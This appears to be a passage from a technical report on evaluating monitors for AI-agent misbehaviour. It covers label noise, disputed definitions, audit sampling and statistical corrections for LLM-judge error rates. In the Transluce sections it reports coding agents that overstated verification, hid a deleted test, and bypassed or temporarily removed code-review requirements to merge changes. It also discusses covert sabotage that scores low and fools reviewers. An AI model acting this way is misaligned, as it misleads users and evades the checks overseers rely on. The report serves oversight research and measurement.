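Researchers have also studied label errors in conformal prediction, which usually produces a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In an early paper, *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on 5% of images. The sets contained the majority's label 93% of the time, above the 90% target. Random errors made the classifier look worse than it was, so the method produced larger sets.

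When Einbinder and colleagues instead relabelled the rarest class as the most common one in simulations, the effect was reversed and coverage fell below 90%. They note that this kind of error is not unusual in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare abnormality as normal. Labelling misbehaviour as normal is the same kind of error. They also prove that for any label noise, some scoring method lowers coverage. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, give a formula for the gap between promised and actual coverage, which can be positive or negative, and a method for correcting it when label errors depend only on the true class. When the noise level is known, *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) also recovers the threshold that clean labels would have given.

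Wrong labels can make a system too cautious to be useful. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) lets a language model decline questions to keep its errors within a set limit. The model answered 85% of questions when the calibration labels were clean, but only 8.5% after 10% of the labels were randomly flipped. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a similar method to decide when to accept a language model's judgement of which of two answers is better. Errors stayed below the 10% target with up to 20% of labels flipped, but at 20% many configurations accepted almost no judgements.

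Wrong labels undermine a guarantee on recall in the same way. Suppose 20 of an operator's 100 confirmed cases of misbehaviour are really harmless. A threshold low enough to catch 90 of the 100 must flag at least 10 of those 20. If the 20 resemble ordinary traffic, the monitor will flag about half of all harmless sessions, and the operator will get 500,000 alerts a week even though the guarantee is met.

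Both 2026 papers describe this caution as a good way to fail, and it is better than exceeding the limit unnoticed. But their experiments used randomly flipped labels. If the calibration labels were wrong on the same cases as the tested model, the system would accept too much.

### When errors depend on the case

Even within a class, labellers get some kinds of example wrong more often than others. METR's analysis agents were more lenient towards an agent with a persuasive excuse, and a script that searched for refusal phrases was wrong about some models far more often than others. Class-conditional noise doesn't capture this pattern, because under it every example in a class has the same chance of being mislabelled.

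Suppose 5% of traffic is harmless sessions that handle credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Labellers wrongly mark 40% of these sessions as misbehaviour, but make no such mistakes on other harmless sessions. Overall, b is still 2% and a is still 30%, so the formula still gives a threshold of 2.68%. But every session that handles credentials now has at least a 40% chance of being labelled misbehaviour, so a monitor that has learned this pattern flags all of them, about 50,000 a week. In all other sessions b is zero, and the monitor raises an alert only when the true probability of misbehaviour reaches 3.8%, almost four times the level the operator wanted.

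Wrong labels can also reverse the ranking of two monitors. Suppose that 70 of the 100 misbehaving sessions in a week are overt and 30 are covert, and that labellers recognise all of the overt ones and none of the covert ones. The first monitor catches 63 overt sessions and no covert ones, and the second catches 49 overt and 24 covert. Measured recall is 90% for the first and 70% for the second, but true recall is 63% and 73%. An operator who relied on measured recall would choose the worse monitor, even if they knew that labellers miss exactly 30% of misbehaviour.

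The Neyman-Pearson adjustment would make the threshold less accurate here. If one session in 1,000 in the harmless pool is covert misbehaviour and the monitor flags none of it, the ordinary threshold is already about right. The adjustment assumes that the monitor catches 90% of the hidden cases, the same share as for labelled cases, so it lowers the threshold until the true false positive rate is 0.19% instead of 0.1%.

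*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers label errors whose rate varies from case to case. It shows that, under certain conditions, a monitor with close to the best possible AUROC on noisy labels is also close to the best on true labels. The bound on the true shortfall includes a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the highest error rate for any session. This factor is 2.5 when ρ is 30% and grows without limit as ρ approaches 50%. Another factor depends on how much more common the misbehaviour label is than actual misbehaviour, and it is nearly 200 with the example deployment's base rate and 2% of harmless sessions mislabelled. With ρ at 30%, a shortfall of 0.001 on the noisy labels could then mean one of 0.49 on the true labels, which is too large for the bound to be useful. The bound doesn't apply if labellers always miss covert sabotage, because their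 error rate on it is then 100%.

Most of the corrections above exclude such errors by assumption, and Yao and colleagues leave them to future work. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which uses imperfect labels to estimate the best AUROC any monitor could reach, also says that its model does not cover arbitrary errors of this kind. Estimating a and b separately for different kinds of session would fix the problem with credentials, because the operator can see which sessions handle them. It would not help with the covert sabotage, because labellers have marked all those sessions harmless, so the operator cannot tell from the labels that they form a separate kind.

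## When experts disagree about what counts as misbehaviour

The corrections for wrong labels all assume that every session has a correct label, though a labeller may miss it. Some sessions have no correct label yet, because the operator's definition of misbehaviour does not determine one. Two engineers can read the same transcript, agree on what the agent did, and still label it differently.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a case that readers could judge differently. A user complained that a new link was missing from a website's menu. The agent found that the code had never gone live, published it, and ran several checks that passed. It could not log in to see the menu, but it still listed the link under "Verified working". A strict reader would call that a false claim of verification, while a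 lenient one would call it a fair inference, since the agent had written the link into the page and the update had gone through.

In another session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. A reviewer who labels this report honest has probably overlooked the deletion, so the label is a mistake rather than a difference of opinion about what counts as misbehaviour.

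Experts can also disagree about whether working around a restriction is misbehaviour. One agent repeatedly overrode the rules protecting a project's main code so that it could merge its changes. The user didn't object and asked for more changes. The user may have been glad to skip the usual process, and if so, it is unclear whether the agent did anything wrong.

### Telling a wrong label from a disputed one

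Adding reviewers reduces labelling mistakes. If each reviewer independently mislabels 10% of sessions, a majority vote of three is wrong on 2.8% of sessions and a majority vote of five on 0.9%. But suppose 60% of competent reviewers would call a particular session misbehaviour and 40% would not. A panel of three would then label it misbehaviour 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 would do so 98% of the time. The larger panel gives a more repeatable label, but that label only reflects which view is more common. Someone has to decide what the definition covers to settle the case.

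An operator can tell careless errors from real differences of opinion by giving reviewers some of the same sessions again weeks later, without their earlier labels. Careless errors tend to change on the second reading, while real differences of opinion persist. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used this idea to re-examine tests of machine-learning classifiers. They estimated how consistent each annotator was, removed the inconsistency as noise, and compared the classifier's output with each annotator's stable opinion instead of a single agreed label. For detecting toxic online comments, this lowered the measured AUROC from 0.95 to 0.73.

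Much of that drop would remain even with a better classifier, because no single answer can match people who hold opposite views. People probably disagree more about rude comments than about deleted tests, so the size of the drop may not carry over to AI misbehaviour. A reviewer can also be consistent but wrong, for example by misreading the same kind of log every time, so the operator should also show reviewers the evidence that the others relied on. If they then agree, the label was wrong, but if they accept the evidence and still disagree, the case is disputed.

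### Votes, soft labels and juries

Majority vote is the usual way to combine labels. It takes little effort, removes most random errors, and gives each session the single label that most threshold rules require. However, it treats a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict. It also ignores expertise, so if two general reviewers outvote the one security engineer on a panel, the label may be worse than the engineer's alone.

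A soft label records the share of reviewers who call a session misbehaviour. If two of five do, the label is 0.4, and ten such alerts count as four true positives. Precision then means the share of alerts that a randomly chosen reviewer would confirm, which is reasonable to report when experts haven't agreed on a definition.

Soft labels also keep mistakes that a majority vote would remove. Suppose three reviewers label every session in the example deployment, and each wrongly marks a different 0.1% of the harmless ones. The soft labels then add up to about 1,000 false cases a week, ten times the number of real cases. If the mistakes were independent, a majority vote would leave only about three of these false cases a week.

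*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) objects that a soft label shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. A label of 0.4 could mean that every security engineer objected and no product manager did. The paper's alternative requires the operator to choose whose judgment counts. A model learns to predict how each annotator would label a new item. The operator then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict.

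In one study, 18 moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries classified 14% of the comments differently from juries that mirrored the dataset's own mix of annotators. The study's system also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) also models annotators separately instead of reducing their labels to a majority vote.

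A jury makes it explicit whose judgements count, but it does not show that the choice of jurors is right. An operator with a commercial interest in few alerts could fill the jury with lenient reviewers. The method also needs many annotators who have each labelled many items, which few operators have for agent transcripts. A small team can get most of the benefit by naming, before anyone sees the monitor's results, who decides each kind of dispute. For example, the security team could rule on disabled safeguards, and the people who rely on an agent's reports could rule on misleading ones.

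### Scoring the monitor under several definitions

An operator can also leave the dispute open and calculate the error rates under each definition. Suppose experts dispute 900 of the sessions counted as harmless in the example deployment, perhaps because the agent exaggerated how thoroughly it had checked its work. At threshold B, the monitor flags 70 of the 100 clear cases of misbehaviour, 270 of the disputed sessions and 0.1% of the rest, which makes 1,339 alerts in total.

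| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving sessions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 70% | 34% |
| Precision | 5.2% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 0.127% | 0.1% |

The monitor, threshold and alerts are the same in both columns, but the monitor appears five times as precise and half as sensitive under the broad definition.

Leaving disputed sessions in the harmless pool raises the threshold, just as hidden misbehaviour does. Calculating the threshold with and without them shows how much they raise it.

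If one threshold is acceptable under every reasonable definition, the operator can use it without settling the argument. Otherwise, someone still has to choose a definition. This method also takes more labelling, and it lets a developer advertise only the most flattering figure unless it commits to reporting all of them.

### A hospital alarm under different definitions

A well-documented case comes from medicine, where hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 7% involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays, with a precision of 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to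 0.83.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. Wong's team used criteria closer to those of US public health agencies and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

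Operators who define misbehaviour as whatever their staff reported are making a similar choice to Epic's.

The Michigan study changed the definition, the timing and the hospital together, so it can't show how much each change mattered. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) varied only the definition in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran a newer version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits and scored the same predictions against three established definitions. The precision figures are for thresholds that balance missed cases against false alarms.

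| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1, for hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but its precision is higher under Sepsis-3, which classifies more than twice as many patients as septic. At a threshold of 9, the model flags about 42,000 visits, and about 4,800 of them (about 11%) meet the Sepsis-3 definition. Only 2,366 visits in the study meet the SEP-1 definition, so even if the model flagged all of them, its precision under SEP-1 would be about 5.6%.

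Performance also varies with the setting, as it does for AI monitors. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in four US health systems. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, the AUROC for predicting Sepsis-3 within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly every patient is seriously ill and septic patients stand out less. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

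### Separating what happened from how bad it was

Reviewers can resolve some disputes by labelling what happened separately from how severe it was. Two engineers may agree that an agent skipped a required check and disagree only about whether that deserves an alert. Separate labels preserve their agreement about the event and let the operator choose a different response for each level of severity.

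Transluce used this design in August 2026 to measure misbehaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions, from the public dataset SWE-chat and from its own staff's use of coding agents. A judge built on Claude Opus 5 looked for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. For each behaviour, the judge recorded whether it occurred, whether that was a "tough call", and whether the case was "severe".

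A case is severe if it has serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live, or if the conduct is flagrant. In one severe case, an agent removed the requirement that someone review its changes, merged the changes, and then restored the requirement. In a milder case, an agent used an option to skip automatic checks, although none had failed, and then submitted its work for human review. Under the judge's instructions, both cases are monitor evasion, but only the first is severe.

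*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* prints both rubrics in full, and their rules settle many disputes. Telling the user about a bypass or undoing it later does not excuse it. A user who knew about the bypass and said "yes" has given permission, but a general instruction to get the job done does not count as permission. Because the rules are written down, another team that disagrees with one can change it and relabel the sessions.

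The team developed the rubrics in several rounds:

1. Claude Fable drafted each rubric from a short description and annotated transcripts, and the researchers revised it by hand.
2. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checked cases that the judge had marked severe, and compared its labels with a small set of their own.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe finding and decided whether it should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

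This process mainly guards against false findings of severe misbehaviour. It shows much less about how many severe cases the judge missed, particularly since the rubrics require the judge to treat anything unknown as not severe.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

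An operator who applied one collection's base rate to the other could be wrong by a factor of about 20. The tasks, users and models also differed, so the gap does not show that Transluce's agents behaved better. One SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Many other sessions required no review, so under this definition they could not contain evasion. A team that writes more rules for its agents may therefore measure more misbehaviour even if the agents act the same.

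The judge flags a session as a "tough call" when repeated readings would split about evenly, or when its verdict changes as it works through the rubric. Under its instructions, possible disagreement from a stricter or more lenient reader is not enough. The flag is therefore useful for finding sessions that are borderline under Transluce's definition, but it can miss sessions where other experts would reject the definition itself.

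People can also disagree about severity. Zhang notes that a transcript often doesn't show how much a skipped test mattered, and that some users withdrew their own complaints. Using separate labels for what happened and how severe it was keeps these disagreements from affecting the count of incidents.

### The cut-off in the definition and the threshold for an alert

When misbehaviour comes in degrees, its definition may need a numerical cutoff. This cutoff is easy to confuse with the alert threshold, especially if both are on the same scale. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used the same number for both.

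Their monitor watches a model during finetuning, which is further training on a specialised dataset. Training on bad medical advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To measure this, the researchers put 72 open-ended questions to saved copies of the model at regular intervals, and GPT-4o graded the answers. A copy counts as dangerous if the share of misaligned answers exceeds a cut-off. The monitor estimates that share from the model's activations alone and raises an alert if the estimate exceeds the same cut-off.

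The researchers compared cut-offs on 624 saved copies using the F0.5 score, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. The counts of flags and errors below are calculated from their published percentages.

| | Cut-off of 5% | Cut-off of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that count as dangerous | 188 | 167 |
| Copies flagged | 164 | 163 |
| Dangerous copies missed | 30 (16.0%) | 14 (8.4%) |
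| Safe copies flagged | 6 (1.4%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| F0.5 | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The two scores are almost equal, and Nghiem and colleagues chose 6% for its much lower miss rate. But the monitor's behaviour hardly changed, since raising the cut-off removed only one alert. Misses fell by half mainly because 21 copies no longer counted as dangerous, and the monitor had missed at least 16 of them. If all 72 answers are gradable, the two definitions differ by one bad answer, since four out of 72 is 5.6% and five is 6.9%.

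A lower miss rate is a poor reason to prefer a definition, because any operator can improve a monitor's results by no longer counting the cases it misses. The researchers also give a better reason, which is that a cut-off of 6% lies between the 1.4% they would expect from an ordinary model and the roughly 8% at which misalignment becomes obvious in a model's behaviour. That argument is about what is dangerous and would hold for any monitor.

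The chosen monitor was also checked against a second definition of danger, based on 140 different questions and a different grading scheme. On 468 copies from new datasets, the miss rate was 1.8% and the false positive rate was 2.0% under the original definition, compared with 4.4% and 0.8% under the second. The result therefore does not depend heavily on one set of questions.

In a further test on Qwen 14B, a larger model, the researchers kept the definition of dangerous at 6% and moved only the alert threshold. A monitor calibrated on other models missed all 55 dangerous copies at a threshold of 6%, because its estimates for the new model were too low. At 3.5%, it caught 34 of them without flagging any of the 62 safe copies. The monitor had ranked many of the dangerous copies above every safe one, so lowering the threshold caught them without changing the definition. The researchers picked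 3.5% by looking at the correct answers, so an operator should expect worse results on new data.

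## Using audits to estimate what the monitor misses

Nghiem and colleagues knew that their monitor had missed all 55 dangerous copies of Qwen 14B because they had graded every copy, including those that raised no alert. An operator who reviews only alerts cannot count the misses. At threshold B in the example deployment, reviewers would read the week's 1,070 alerts and find 70 cases of misbehaviour, but they could not tell whether the monitor had missed 3, 30 or 3,000 others.

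Reviewed alerts show how many real cases a stricter threshold would lose. Of the 70 real cases above B, 40 also score above C, so moving to C would lose 30. But nobody has read the sessions below B, so the operator can't work out how many more cases a looser threshold would catch. After a move to C, reviewers would also stop seeing the sessions between B and C, so the operator would get no new evidence for moving back.

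### Verification bias and its correction

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually confirm a positive test result with a biopsy or scan, but they rarely do the same for a negative one, so they discover few of the cases that the test missed. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of them ill. The test catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Doctors verify all 170 positive results but only 10% of the 830 negative ones, and find 2 of the 20 missed cases. Among verified patients, the test appears to catch 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, when it catches 80% of all cases.

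Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It scales up each group separately, according to how much of the group was checked. For a monitor,

recall = (alerts × precision) / (alerts × precision + unflagged sessions × miss share)

where the miss share is the proportion of reviewed unflagged sessions that turn out to be misbehaviour. In Alonzo's example, 2 of the 83 verified negatives were ill, which implies 20 of all 830, and recall comes out at the correct 80 / (80 + 20).

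Inverse-probability weighting applies the same idea to one session at a time. If a session had a probability π of being chosen for review, it counts as 1/π sessions, so one drawn at a rate of 10% stands for ten. The recall at any threshold t is then

recall(t) = (sum of 1/π over reviewed misbehaviour scoring t or more) / (sum of 1/π over all reviewed misbehaviour)

A single audit can evaluate every threshold, including looser ones, even if the operator sampled some kinds of session more heavily than others. This fails if some sessions had no chance of being selected, because no other session can represent them.

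Both corrections assume that, among sessions with the same chance of selection, reviewers are no more likely to pick the bad ones. Alonzo describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain in which this assumption is doubtful. Doctors checked the diagnosis for 62.5% of patients with a positive heart scan and 6.9% of those with a negative one. The scan's sensitivity was 74% among the patients they checked and 24% after correction. But if doctors chose the patients with negative scans who looked most ill, 24% is too low. Without any assumption about how they chose, the data are consistent with any sensitivity from 10% to 83%. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by using a random number generator to choose the sessions. Sessions that users complained about are useful for finding misbehaviour, but they can't replace a random sample.

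Reviewers also have to examine audited sessions as carefully as alerts. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how a test can appear more accurate than it is when doctors confirm positive results with a better method than they use for negative ones. Similarly, reviewers who skimmed the unflagged sessions would overlook some of the monitor's misses and overestimate its accuracy. Mixing audited sessions into the alert queue, without marking which are which, makes skimming less likely.

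### A random audit of threshold B

Suppose the operator reviews a random 5% of the 998,930 sessions that raised no alert at B, or about 50,000 sessions. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 12,500 hours, a week's work for more than 300 people. The sample would contain 1.5 of the 30 missed cases on average, with a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of containing none.

Each missed case that reviewers find counts as 20, so the estimated recall depends heavily on luck.

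| Missed cases found | Chance | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 100% |
| 1 | 34% | 78% |
| 2 | 26% | 64% |
| 3 | 13% | 54% |
| 4 or more | 6% | 47% or less |

No possible audit result gives the true recall of 70%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but the estimated recall averages about 74% because recall is a ratio. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes the same bias in estimates of what share of the relevant documents a search has found.

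Cronin and Vickers (2008) found this instability in medical screening (*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*). In their example of 500 patients, doctors biopsied 40 of the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity was 77% if 2 of the 40 had the disease, 87% if 1 did, and 100% if none did. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had their diagnosis checked, mostly those with high scores. The corrected AUROC was on average close to the true value of 0.75, but the middle 95% of runs ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 fully checked patients would have been about as precise.

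An audit that finds no misses should therefore be reported as a lower limit on recall, not as a recall of 100%. If the 5% sample contains no misses, the operator can be 95% confident that the unflagged sessions contain at most 58, and so that recall is at least 55%. The operator could also spread the work over a year by reviewing 1,000 random sessions a week. That takes 250 hours a week, nearly as much as reviewing the alerts, and the result describes the whole year, during which the agents and the monitor may both have changed.

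These estimates assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly label 0.1% of harmless sessions as misbehaviour, the audit produces about 50 false finds alongside the 1.5 real ones. Each find is weighted by 20, so the false ones add about 1,000 to the estimated number of misses, and the estimated recall falls to about 6%. The operator can correct this by re-examining the 50 or so sessions that reviewers marked as misbehaviour, which is a small job compared with the audit. Real misses that reviewers overlook are harder to recover because they remain among almost 50,000 sessions labelled harmless.

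### Sampling more heavily below the threshold

Most sessions in a random audit score very low and are very unlikely to be misbehaviour. Splitting the week's traffic at thresholds A and B shows where reviews would be more productive.

| Score | Sessions | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| B or above | 1,070 | 70 |
| Between A and B | 9,019 | 20 |
| Below A | 989,911 | 10 |

The middle band is less than 1% of traffic but contains two thirds of the misses. If reviewers read a random half of it, about 4,500 sessions, they would find about 10 misses and double that count to estimate the band's total. The estimate would usually fall between 11 and 29, close enough to the true 20 to guide a decision about lowering the threshold. If they spread the same number of reviews evenly over all unflagged sessions, they would have only a 13% chance of finding any misses.

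Pinterest uses a smoother version of this method to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that draws a new sample every day. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small constant that gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample for the same number of labels. The weights correct for the uneven sampling, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation where Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score, the confidence interval became 63% wider but the estimate stayed right on average.

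Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In another simulation, basing the sampling probabilities on the risk score narrowed the interval by 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it slightly more. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as the plain score did, because the few low-scoring violations in the sample then had very large weights. An optimal set of sampling probabilities exists in theory, but *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out that the standard formula for it requires the operator to already know the quantity the audit is meant to measure.

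Dividing traffic into groups gives some protection against a bad score. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) give each group a number of reviews in proportion to its size, and favour cases with suspicious scores only within each group. For an operator, the groups might be the tools that an agent uses. With 50 labels on a breast-cancer dataset, sampling by score alone was slightly less efficient than random sampling, while the grouped version was 1.65 times as efficient. However, the grouped version didn't always do best, and even the rarest errors in their six datasets occurred in 0.44% of cases, 44 times the base rate in the example deployment.

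None of these methods reveals much about the sessions below A. Suppose reviewers also read 4,500 of those, chosen at random. They would have about a 4% chance of finding any of the ten missed cases. If they found one, it would count as 220 misses, and the estimated recall would drop from 78% to about 23%. If they found none, the operator could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 660 misses below A. True recall could then be anywhere from 9% to 78%, even with an exact count for the middle band. Reviewers would have to read about 236,000 sessions without finding a miss to show, with the same confidence, that no more than ten lie below A. The sessions below A also include any sabotage that an agent has hidden well enough to earn a low score, and a larger audit won't find it if it fools reviewers too.

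### Correcting a judge's count

Nobody can read 236,000 sessions a week by hand, but a language-model judge can. Its count then needs a correction for its own errors. Rogan and Gladen's formula from 1978, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, is

base rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the judge's recall, and specificity is the share of harmless sessions it clears. The same calculation recovers the number of real cases from the alerts that reviewers confirm, but here it is applied to a random sample of all traffic.

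Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.1% of the sample. The estimated base rate is then (0.011 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.11%. But if the specificity is really 98.9%, false positives account for every flag and the estimate falls to zero, and at 98.8% it is negative. To measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 percentage points, the operator would need people to check the judge's labels on about 38,000 harmless sessions. Even then, the margin of error on the base rate would be about as large as the estimate.

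*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how checking too few cases can make an estimate unreliable. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier study, one of 32 women without HIV had tested positive, giving a specificity of 97%. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been below zero.

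Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does. An operator who does this should still publish the original figure. It may be negative by chance, but it may also mean that the judge's error rates on live traffic differ from those on the set used to measure them.

Pinterest has had the same difficulty with its judge. Violations are rare, so Dobi and colleagues write the judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. The company sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the judge's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. A rise in measured prevalence is more likely than a fall to come from labelling errors, so after a sudden rise the team has the judge relabel the same items and asks experts to check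 the violations that most affect the estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct a judge, introduced in 2023, is prediction-powered inference. The operator has the judge label a large random sample, has people label a small random part of it, and subtracts the judge's average overcount:

base rate = judge's flagged share − average of (judge's label − human label)

where labels are 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for harmless. Suppose the judge flags 1.1% of 500,000 sessions. In the 5,000 that people also label, the judge flags 55 and people find 6 real cases. The judge's overcount is 49 out of 5,000, or 0.98%, so the estimated base rate is 0.12%. Nobody has to estimate sensitivity or specificity, and the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the human labels are correct and people label a random part of the sample.

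However, a judge with many false positives adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

base rate = human share + λ × (judge's share of all sessions − judge's share of the human-labelled ones)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all these methods, and the best λ. The table uses these formulas to show the approximate margin of error at 95% confidence, in percentage points, for a base rate of 0.11%, a judge with 90% sensitivity, and 5,000 human labels. It assumes that the judge has labelled far more sessions than people have.

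| Method | Judge with 99% specificity | Judge with 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.09 | ±0.09 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.31 | ±0.10 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.28 | ±0.09 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±0.09 | ±0.07 |

The operator would do better to ignore the weaker judge's labels than to correct them by either of the older methods. PPI++ gives that judge a weight of only 0.09 and gains almost nothing from it. The better judge reduces the margin by about a quarter. These margins are rough, because 5,000 sessions would contain only five or six real cases.

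The gains also tend to be modest in published tests. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applied several versions of the method to R-Judge, a set of agent transcripts labelled for safety risks. The judge's raw estimate was wrong by about 13 percentage points. The corrected methods removed this bias, and their 90% confidence intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone. Matching those intervals with human labels alone would take about 42% to 56% more labels.

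### Reusing a judge's error rates

The Rogan-Gladen correction relies on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Measuring these once and reusing them for every agent can make comparisons between agents less accurate than the raw grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having judges grade two models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

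The correction failed because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. This judge scored 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this score, so when the score is small, any error in it changes the corrected estimate a lot. PPI++, which used separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

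On maths questions, the judges' scores for the two models were close enough that the difference could have been chance. Reusing the error rates still made one model look clearly better, although the two were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats similar scores as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. An operator who compares two agents, or one agent before and after an update, should have people label a sample from each.

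Researchers are also trying to remove such biases directly from the judge's scores. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence so that it is accurate within many groups at once, such as answers written by models from the judge's own family. Its guarantee covers only groups whose errors show up in the information the method has, so it may not extend to a new kind of covert sabotage.

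### Estimating error rates without correct labels

When no trustworthy labels exist, an operator can try to estimate the error rates of several judges from how often they disagree. Latent-class methods do this by treating the true label as an unobserved, or latent, class. Dawid and Skene proposed one in 1979 for doctors who assess the same patients. It starts with a guess at each patient's true condition, for example from a majority vote, and uses these guesses to estimate each doctor's error rate. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to doctors who appear more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

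A simplified version works on the judges in the BAITBENCH study. Prasad and colleagues had a third model, GLM-5.2, label the same 1,258 runs as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Claude disagreed on 6.4% of runs, GPT-5.4 and GLM on 3.6%, and Claude and GLM on 6.5%. Suppose that each judge is wrong equally often on hacked and honest runs, and that their mistakes are independent. Two judges with error rates e₁ and e₂ disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

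disagreement rate = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

Three pairs of judges give three equations, which can be solved for the judges' three unknown error rates without human labels. The error rates come out at about 1.8% for GPT-5.4, 4.8% for Claude and 1.9% for GLM.

These low figures depend on the judges' errors being independent, which looks wrong. If GPT-5.4 and Claude made mistakes independently at those rates, both would be wrong on about one run in the whole collection. Yet the human who checked 25 mostly hard cases disagreed with both judges on five. The human may have been wrong in some of those, but the judges had read the same evidence and probably misread some of it in the same way.

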